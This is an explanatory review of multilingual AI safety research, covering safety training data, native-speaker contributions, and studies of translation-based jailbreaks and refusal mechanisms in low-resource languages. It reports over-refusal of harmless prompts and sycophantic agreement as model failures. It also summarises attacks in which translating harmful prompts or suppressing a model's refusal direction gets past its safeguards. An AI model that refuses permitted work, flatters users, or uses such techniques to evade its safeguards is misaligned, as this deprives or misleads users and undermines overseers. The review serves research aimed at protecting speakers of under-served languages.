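# Native-speaker safety data for low-resource languages and local cultural harms

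## What safety data is, and what a native speaker can contribute

Language models learn mostly from web text, which contains plenty of threats, slurs and dangerous instructions that developers do not want the models to repeat. Developers therefore add a later stage of training on safety data, which consists of examples of harmful requests and suitable answers to them. Most of these examples are in English or come from models that themselves learned mostly from English, but people use the finished models in Hausa, Filipino, Serbian and many other languages. It is an open question how well the English examples protect these users, and what changes when a native speaker helps make the data.

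### How a model learns to handle a harmful request

Safety data starts with the red-team prompt, a request that someone writes to draw a harmful answer from a model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early account of the practice, describes it as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with a model, tried to get something harmful out of it, and chose the more harmful of its responses. This let them steer the conversation toward the most harmful output they could get. The researchers later believed that having workers choose the more harmful response had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

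A safety demonstration is a prompt of this kind paired with the answer the model should give. A person can write the answer, but it often comes from a generator, a language model that produces training data for another model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with a published training recipe, describes replacing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older examples with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.

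In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the demonstrations. SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the demonstrated answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This raises the probability of that answer word by word. The model therefore learns the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse, and if the demonstrated refusals are stilted, it learns to refuse in stilted language.

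Training on preference pairs usually follows SFT. A preference pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. The label can come from a person or from a model judge, a language model that rates other models' answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, followed the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the preference pairs (about 1.5%).

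Some developers also use a guard model, a separate classifier such as Llama Guard that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe without changing the main model's parameters. Guard models need labelled examples too, and language models generate many of these. GPT models produced 85% of the training set for the guard model WildGuard, according to *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025).

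### What preference training rewards

The commonest way to train on preference pairs used to be reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single classification loss could do the same work. For one preference pair, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

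$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The ratio $r(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the model to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs.

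A small invented example makes the behaviour of the formula visible. Set $\beta = 1$, and take a Hausa prompt for which the reference model produces the preferred refusal with probability 0.02 and the harmful answer with probability 0.02 as well. (Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. Now compare two ways in which training might go:

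| | Preferred refusal | Harmful answer | All other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Run A | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Run B | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.9875 | 0.22 |

In run A, the probability of the refusal doubles and that of the harmful answer halves, so the difference of logarithms is $\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 4$. In run B, the probability of the refusal halves and that of the harmful answer drops to an eighth of its starting value, so the difference is $\log \tfrac{1}{2} - \log \tfrac{1}{8} = \log 4$. Since $\sigma(\log 4) = 0.8$, the loss is 0.22 in both runs, even though run B made the refusal less likely. The lost probability has gone to other replies, perhaps a better refusal, broken Hausa or a different harmful answer. The formula has no term for these replies.

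The DPO loss has no term for good Hausa either. It rewards widening the gap between two answers, relative to the gap in the reference model. Suppose a machine translation left the preferred refusal so clumsy that the reference model gives it a probability of 0.0002. Doubling that to 0.0004 lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling 0.02 to 0.04, because the formula divides each answer's probability by the reference model's probability for the same answer.

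Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the effect seen in Run B in models of several families and call it likelihood displacement. When they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs whose two answers were very similar in the model's internal representation caused most of the damage, and filtering them out prevented it. Preferred answers that start losing probability also tend to keep losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports experiments in which 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in each of the next three. This mechanism isn't specific to low-resource languages, but a model that writes poor Hausa presumably has more bad Hausa for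 the probability to shift to.

### How researchers score the result

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured both with MSafeTemp, a corpus of model-written prompts in up to 60 languages. On one of its test sets, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless ones.

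A model with a weak command of the language may reply with something irrelevant or incoherent. This non-engagement does no harm, but it isn't really a refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success as one minus the refusal rate, which leaves no separate category for non-engagement. If such replies are counted as refusals, a model that cannot write Hausa can look safe for that reason alone.

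Language models do most of this scoring, since a study may have tens of thousands of answers to rate. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) warn that these model judges are probably less reliable in languages with little data. They expect synthetic training text to be worse in those languages too, since it is best where models are already good. Such a language could then lack both decent synthetic data and a reliable way to detect bad data.

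### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of the term. The most common criterion was a lack of data, most often labelled data. Some papers also counted missing software tools, a shortage of linguists or a community's political position.

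For example, *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) classifies Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria and southern Niger, as low-resource, even though it estimates that Hausa has about 120 million first-language and 80 million second-language speakers. Other estimates are much lower. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) puts the total at 80 million, and Hausa's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train models, at 0.0036%. Icelandic has about 390,000 speakers and made up 0.0415% of the archive in September 2025, according to *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025). The comparison is rough because the two crawls are about two years apart, but even on the lowest count of Hausa speakers, Icelandic has over ten times Hausa's share of the archive with about one two-hundredth of the speakers.

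Labelled safety data is even scarcer. Muhammad and colleagues, in their survey of Hausa language technology, list only one study of toxicity detection, with a dataset of about 801 social media posts.

### Global harm, local harm and localisation

More text would not settle which requests are harmful. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), who built the Aya red-teaming dataset at the company Cohere, distinguish global harms from local ones in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, and many later studies use this distinction. A global harm is one that people in nearly every society recognise as harm. Their example is a question in Spanish asking how to end one's life with a household product. A local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture, history, law or dialect to recognise. Their example is a question in Filipino that means "Why shouldn't the Badjao be educated?"

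An outsider can tell that the Filipino question is loaded, but probably does not know that the Badjao are an indigenous people of the Philippines whom the education system has left out. A model that answers by listing reasons would give arguments for an exclusion that already exists. Local harms can also be in the language itself, such as a slur that no dictionary marks as one.

The cheapest way to get safety data in a new language is to translate English data, but the translation keeps the people, institutions and customs of the original. For example, one Hausa test prompt from Lemofouet and colleagues is about stealing candles from Bath and Body Works, an American chain of shops. Localisation also replaces these references with ones from the target culture, so the shop might become a stall in a Kano market.

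Even so, a localised prompt about theft from a market stall describes a global harm, because localisation takes a harm that somebody has already written down, usually in English, and changes the setting. The question about the Badjao, by contrast, has no obvious English original. A dataset can therefore be full of local names but contain few local harms, which is why it matters a good deal who did what in making it.

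### Four roles for a native speaker

A native speaker can take part as author, editor, checker or judge. An author writes prompts or answers and chooses their subjects, so only an author can introduce a harm that nobody else had thought of. An editor corrects text that a translator or generator has produced. Editors can fix the grammar, restore a meaning that the translation softened or replace an American shop with a local one, but they mostly keep to the subjects they receive. A checker accepts or rejects finished items, and so can only make a dataset smaller. A judge rates models' answers, either to label preference pairs for training or to score a test.

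Authors, editors and judges also contribute to different parts of training. SFT trains the model to reproduce the answer's wording, so the model learns directly from the language an author or editor writes. In DPO, it learns from a judge's choice between two answers, and if both are in bad Hausa, the judge can only pick one of them.

Datasets called "human" or "culturally grounded" vary widely in what native speakers contributed. Native speakers wrote only the prompts for the Aya red-teaming dataset. When Aakanksha and colleagues created training data, language models generated more prompts from these and wrote the answers, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair. HausaSafeLM, the Hausa dataset of Lemofouet and colleagues, has 10,000 machine-translated examples, of which human editors corrected 3,000.

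MSafeTemp is at the far end of this range. Its prompts use real local names in dozens of languages, but models wrote, translated, localised and filtered them, starting from English prompts that in many cases a model had probably written too. Native or fluent speakers then checked a sample, making 600 judgements in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with only 65% of the "harmless" ones, even though a model judge had passed those prompts. Some of the over-refusal that Neuwinger and colleagues measured may therefore have been reasonable caution, as they acknowledge.

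They had practical reasons for building the corpus this way. Recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant work is slow and expensive, and human red-teaming is seldom done at scale in low-resource languages. Generators often refuse to write or even translate harmful prompts, but the template method of Neuwinger and colleagues avoids much of this problem and produces over a million prompts.

A model can now fill each of the four roles, if imperfectly. Whether a native speaker still adds something that a generator doesn't may well depend on the role, because a generator's fluency and local knowledge need not improve together. A generator with faultless Hausa would leave an editor little grammar to correct, but it might still never produce the Hausa equivalent of the question about the Badjao.

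## Tests that translate harmful prompts out of English

The simplest way to test whether English safety data protects Hausa speakers is to take harmful prompts that a model refuses in English, translate them into Hausa and count the harmful answers. Researchers have run such tests since 2023 and have now covered about eighty languages. Most tests start from English test sets, so they measure global harm and reveal little about local harm. Even the rates for global harm are harder to interpret than they look, because meaning can be lost when the prompt is translated and again in the reply.

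### The first results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests from an English test set into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. Annotators then sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. These are the percentages for eight of the languages:

| | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
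| English (untranslated) | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

People usually quote this study's figure of 79%, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four rows). The same count gives 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. The 79% figure applies to an attacker who can try all four low-resource languages. For someone who speaks only Guarani, the average rate across the four, about 35%, is more relevant. The gap between low-resource and other languages is large by either measure.

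Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, using MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts in English. Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one language to 44.8% of the prompts, and GPT-4 to 27.3%.

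Yong and colleagues relied on machine translation alone, so bad translations might have produced part of the gap they found. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) had professional translators correct the machine translations twice for the XSafety benchmark, described in *All Languages Matter*. The translators changed 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. ChatGPT still gave unsafe answers to 37.4% of the Bengali items and 18.3% of the Hindi ones, compared with 1.0% in English. The unsafe rate for Vicuna, an open model, was 6.0% in English and 81.6% in Bengali.

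The smaller gaps in XSafety are less certain. ChatGPT also graded the answers, after machine translation into English, and human annotators disagreed with 11.5% of its verdicts, while the difference between English and Spanish was only 7.5 points. Most of the 2,800 items came from a Chinese test set, and the researchers removed those tied to China to make the benchmark universal. This makes the languages easier to compare but excludes local harms that the original set contained.

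### Newer models

By 2026, translation alone worked less well against some commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, translated MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, kept the 47 with the best translation scores, and checked the replies of seven models by hand. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili).

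They contrast this with a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Kiswahili in 2023. That figure is very unlikely to come from translation alone, because only 44.8% of the MultiJail prompts drew an unsafe answer from ChatGPT in at least one language. It presumably comes from the part of the 2023 study that added instructions meant to defeat the safeguards. The models have probably improved, but by less than the difference between the two rates.

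*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, compares 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a larger set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. Whether safety drops outside English now depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a perfect safety score of 1.00 on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.65 on the English set to 0.53 on the larger one, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.49 to 0.52. English makes up a quarter of the larger set, which dilutes the differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the other three languages alone works out at about 0.49.

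The widest test so far, reported in *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), covers ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and its results are much worse than the four-language results. Of the prompts a model answered safely in English, an average of 21.9% drew an unsafe answer after translation for the best model and 44.4% for the worst. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account by Welo Data, a company that sells evaluation services, describes how the test was done. Commercial systems translated prompts from five existing test sets, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader scored over 210,000 replies, or roughly 266 per model and language. The company had these replies by December 2025, so the models are at least a year old.

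### The bypass rate

Migone's measure is a bypass rate conditioned on English safety. Let $E$ be the set of prompts that a model answers safely in English. The bypass rate for language $L$ is then

$$B_L = \frac{\text{number of prompts in } E \text{ that get an unsafe answer in } L}{\text{number of prompts in } E}$$

The condition removes prompts that already fail in English, for which translation isn't to blame. Take two invented models, each tested on the same 100 harmful prompts:

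| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 80 | 50 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in Hausa | 20 | 10 |
| Unsafe in both languages | 15 | 45 |
| Bypass rate | 20/80 = 25% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Unsafe in Hausa overall | 35% | 55% |

Model B has the lower bypass rate, but it gives Hausa speakers unsafe answers far more often than Model A does. B answers fewer prompts safely in English, so fewer can become unsafe in Hausa. The two rates also cover different prompts, because B's rate leaves out the 50 that B fails in English, and A may well answer many of those safely.

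Keeping only the prompts that every model answers safely in English would give yet another ranking. Migone tried three ways of conditioning on the same replies, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The study is therefore good evidence that translation defeats many English refusals, but it doesn't reliably show which model a Hausa speaker should choose.

Chance also raises the bypass rate. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If every prompt has a 20% chance of an unsafe answer in either language, then 20% of the prompts that got safe answers in English will get unsafe ones in Hausa, which gives a bypass rate of 20% with no language gap. Running the same prompts a second time in English would show how large this effect is.

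Welo Data reported that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, which include many African languages, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. It attributed the pattern to how little data the models had seen. Migone found much the same ordering of families across models, but cautions that it is confounded with degenerate translations, so a high rate for a family could reflect weak protection, garbled prompts or both. Models also differed in how the families ranked, and those differences held up under every control. Bad translation alone is unlikely to explain them, since all ten models received the same prompts.

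### English is not always the safest language

The tests so far suggest that models are less safe in lower-resource languages, though this isn't true of every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with a particular randomness setting. They asked each prompt ten times per language, which gave 1.9 million replies. English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations.

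To find out why prompts fail, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the model configuration is the student and the prompt is the question. The probability that configuration $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

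where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. Four of the quantities matter most:

- $\theta_j$ is the configuration's general safety, in whatever language.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the difficulty that this one prompt has in this one language, beyond the other three.

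The remaining two parameters are refinements. $\delta_{jL}$ lets a configuration be better or worse in a particular language, and $\alpha_i$ describes how sharply a prompt separates safe configurations from unsafe ones.

For example, set $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and take a configuration with $\theta = 2$ and a prompt with $\beta = 0$. In English the probability of a safe answer is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. In a language with $\gamma = 0.5$ it falls to $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. If this prompt also has $\tau = 1.5$, the probability falls to $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. An attack success rate would show only that the prompt draws unsafe answers more often. In the model, most of the drop comes from the prompt's $\tau$, so evaluators should check the translation before concluding that the language is the cause.

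This division cannot be determined from the replies alone, because adding 1 to $\gamma_L$ and subtracting 1 from every $\tau_{iL}$ in that language leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to assume that most values of $\tau$ are near zero, and they held the values especially close to zero for 40 prompts that behaved alike across languages. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than expected for the language as a whole, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. Particular prompts thus caused more trouble in low-resource languages, even where the overall rate was no worse than in English.

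The 22 reversed configurations come from only three model families. They include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its reversal can't matter much in practice. On a sample of XSafety, the count was again 22, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of Grok's, so which models do worse in English seems to depend partly on the prompts.

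These results don't really contradict Migone's, because MultiJail's lowest-resource languages are Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. A model that handles those well may still do badly in a language with a hundredth as much text.

### When the translation is at fault

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 translations from MultiJail, which had supposedly been translated by native speakers. The raters judged 40 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total. In one case, a request about stealing a car had become a request about warming it.

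Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. It mattered much more among the 50 most anomalous prompts, six of which the researchers traced to severe mistranslation. The native speakers also reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme $\tau$ values. In 12 of them they saw a cultural mismatch, such as an American slur or institution that means little to a Thai reader, or a phrase that sounds less threatening in the other language. The sample is small, but no automatic translation score would have caught these cases.

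A bad translation can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. It may hide the harmful intent, so that the model answers a request it would have refused, or it may garble the request, leaving the model nothing to comply with. In a further experiment by Marx and Dunaiski with longer conversations, languages with better translations had more harmful answers (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, but over only a handful of languages). Machine-translated tests may therefore understate what a fluent speaker could get from a model. Localising the prompts, as Neuwinger and colleagues did for MSafeTemp, can also raise or lower the rate.

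Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote harmful requests directly in the target languages instead of translating them from English. The test used 14 requests each in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English counterparts, 55% of the Yoruba requests, 50% of the Igbo, 40% of the Hausa and 35% of the Igala.

The English requests were blunt while the others were set in a familiar cultural context, so the comparison varies both framing and language. The program that counted refusals also looked for English phrases, so it could count a polite refusal in good Yoruba as compliance. Faruna acknowledges the weak classifier and calls for native speakers to review the prompts. The study documents a harmful answer in each of the four languages, but with 14 prompts and these confounds, it can't show how common such failures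 are or what causes them.

### Replies that are neither harmful nor refusals

Two thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani in 2023 were neither harmful answers nor refusals. Instead, it repeated phrases, explained a single alarming word, mistook a computer script for a stage play, or only named the language and translated the request into English. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect non-engagement rather than refusal.

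Hmong is the clearest case. Its attack success rate of 29% was little more than half of Zulu's 53%. But if one leaves out the unclear replies, 86% of the rest were harmful in Hmong, against 76% in Zulu. GPT-4 almost never refused in Hmong. It mostly failed to do what the request asked, and a later model with better Hmong and the same safety training could turn many of those failures into harmful answers. (The calculation is rough, since the requests that GPT-4 managed to follow may not be typical.)

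A more recent experiment found this pattern in small models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests with a web page that the model could choose to open. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters opened the page for 61.7% of the English requests and 92.1% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. But when they opened it, they gave harmful answers less often in those four languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%). Four larger commercial models gave harmful answers more often in the four languages (60.7%) than in English (46.5%) after opening the page.

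Nawal and colleagues audited non-harmful replies that the small models gave when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% either cited difficulty with the language or were unusable, so the models had not become more careful. In one Hausa training experiment, the base model appeared to refuse everything.

Non-engagement can also make a model look more dangerous. Tests like Faruna's look for phrases of refusal, so they count a page of incoherent Igala as compliance. The remedy is a third category for non-engagement, which Yong and colleagues already had in 2023 and which XL-SafetyBench, a benchmark of local harms, measures separately.

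Non-engagement doesn't explain every surprising result. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it had not understood them. They found that Grok had failed to understand in just 2.2% of cases, and that it remained six to nine points more unsafe in English than in the low-resource languages.

Some researchers try to keep a model's language ability from affecting the results. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, dropped the copyright prompts from a test of Llama-3.1-8B because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the remaining prompts, the model gave no unsafe answers in 75 English attempts and 35 in 375 attempts across five other languages. A small guard model labeled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker has checked the Yoruba labels.

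Researchers can also analyze only the prompts that the model demonstrably understood. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes asking Gemini to restate what each prompt requested, which it did correctly for 70.4% of them. Restricting the analysis to those prompts changed the estimated effect of translating part of a prompt from 5.3 to 4.6 points for Spanish, and from 5.3 to 6.0 for Chinese. But translation itself affects which prompts a model understands. The remaining prompts are probably simpler than the full set, so the restricted estimates apply to a different set of prompts, and the paper uses them only as a sensitivity check on the main result.

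A forced choice between prepared answers avoids the problem of incoherent replies, because the model writes nothing. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree with users regardless of the facts. The researchers prepared two answers to each prompt in 38 languages, one that agreed and one that declined or disagreed, and recorded which one the model gave the higher average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). All six models favoured the agreeing answer more often in languages such as Khmer and Lao than in high-resource ones, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points. Fluency may still affect the results, because the probabilities also depend on how natural each translated answer is.

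### Averages and the worst language

Any overall rate also depends on how the languages are combined. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The average of the five is 54%, far above the English rate and far below the Tajik one. Adding ten European languages with rates as low as English's would bring the average below 25%, but the Tajik rate would still be 92.0%.

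A developer tracking overall progress can use an average, one worried about attackers can use Yong and colleagues' any-language count, and a speaker of Tajik needs the rate for Tajik. Publishing each language's rate separately would serve all three purposes, and the worst language deserves separate mention because an average obscures it most.

The worst of many measurements tends to look worse than it is. If all 78 languages in a study like Migone's had a true rate of 30%, and each were measured on an independent sample of 266 prompts, the highest measured rate would still be near 37% by chance. The worst language therefore needs a second test before anyone concludes much from its rank. Chance variation of that size can't explain the 67-point gap between Belarusian and Tajik, but some of the gap might come from a classifier mistaking incoherent Tajik for compliance. A Tajik speaker would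 have to read the replies to find out.

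## Studies of model internals: why safety learned in English transfers unevenly

Counting harmful answers can't show whether a model failed to detect the harm in a Hausa request or detected it and answered anyway. So researchers have begun to examine the activations of open models, which are the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and replying. Some conclude that languages share one safety mechanism, while others conclude that low-resource languages barely connect to it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure the signal for harm.

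### Four proposed causes

The most obvious cause is a shortage of pretraining text. A model trained on little Khmer text has had little chance to learn how threats and euphemisms are phrased in the language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grouped 23 languages by their share of the Common Crawl web archive and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with a share above 1%, 78.9% in languages with 0.1–1%, and 43.9% in languages below 0.1%.

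This is a correlation, and languages with little web text usually also have little safety data and poor machine translation. Refusal rates also vary by model. In the lowest group, they were 70.3% for Gemma 2 and 28.8% for Qwen2.5. A related language may also help. Qwen2.5-14B was far safer in Belarusian, which has 5.1 million native speakers, than in Yoruba, which has 47 million, perhaps because Belarusian is close to Russian.

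Tokenization may weaken the signal further. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model processes, and it tends to break words into more pieces in languages that were rare in the text used to build it. For Qwen2.5-7B, Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, counted 1.07 pieces per word of the English original in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu. The model has to reassemble the meaning from these pieces and could lose some of the evidence of harm.

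In the nine languages Balani and Panda studied, the harm signal tended to be weaker where the tokenizer split words into more pieces. But Hindi (5.34 pieces per word) kept most of its signal, while Amharic (5.16) lost nearly all of it in the hardest test. With so few languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce text, and they don't claim that tokenization is a cause.

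A third proposal is that models do much of their intermediate processing in something close to English. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) describes a logit lens test that compares the probability of a correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent at each layer. Llama 2 shows English words in its intermediate layers even when the input isn't English, according to a summary of this work in *Getting More from Less* (2024). *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) extends the method to sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, none of them low-resource.

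The most direct evidence about safety comes from Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that 90–95% of the characters in this reasoning were in English script, even when the model replied in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil or Malayalam. The logit lens also showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" about halfway through the layers. These observations don't establish that the model needs English to refuse.

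If it does, a Hausa idiom with no good English equivalent could lose its harmful meaning. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, but its experiments don't test it.

The last proposed cause is how the model represents harm. Safety training, mostly in English, ties certain activations to refusal, and a harmful prompt in another language may not produce them. Faruna gives this explanation and cites an earlier finding that training with human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. That result fits this explanation, but it would also fit the other three.

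### Measuring a signal for harm

Most of these studies start from a difference of averages. For a language $L$, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations $\mu$ of each group at a chosen layer, and subtract:

$$r_L = \mu(\text{harmful prompts in } L) - \mu(\text{harmless prompts in } L)$$

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, so $r_L$ is an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions. Papers call it a refusal direction or a harmfulness direction. Oppong and colleagues compare the arrow for another language with the English one by computing a retained component:

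$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

The value is 100% if harm shifts the activations as far along the English direction in language $L$ as in English. It is zero if harm doesn't shift them along that direction, and negative if harm shifts them the opposite way.

Comparing arrows gives only correlational evidence, because a model may contain a pattern that it never uses. A causal study strengthens or suppresses the pattern and checks whether refusals change.

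### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known causal study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to build a dataset called PolyRefuse, then tested models from four families. Suppressing the English refusal direction made the models answer more of the harmful prompts in every language. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, so the mechanism is not specific to English.

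Strengthening a direction had the reverse effect, and in most languages the models answered almost no harmful prompts. The exception was Yoruba, the one clearly low-resource language, in which Gemma 2 still answered 28% of harmful prompts, down from 58%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Their separation scores only loosely support this explanation. In Llama 3.1, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model answered 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

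*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but the model still answered 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and 43% in Tajik, down from 92%.

The paper concludes that directions from badly protected languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This is mostly right for Bashkir, since suppressing its direction raised the English rate only from 4.9% to 5.9%. But suppressing the Tajik direction raised the Belarusian rate from 25% to 72%. Languages seem to share refusal directions to varying degrees, at least in this one model.

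Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B for "safety neurons", which matter for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They then identified the ones English shares with each of several other languages, including Korean, Bengali and Nepali. Disabling these shared neurons raised attack success rates in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling the same number of random neurons raised them by at most 1.4 points.

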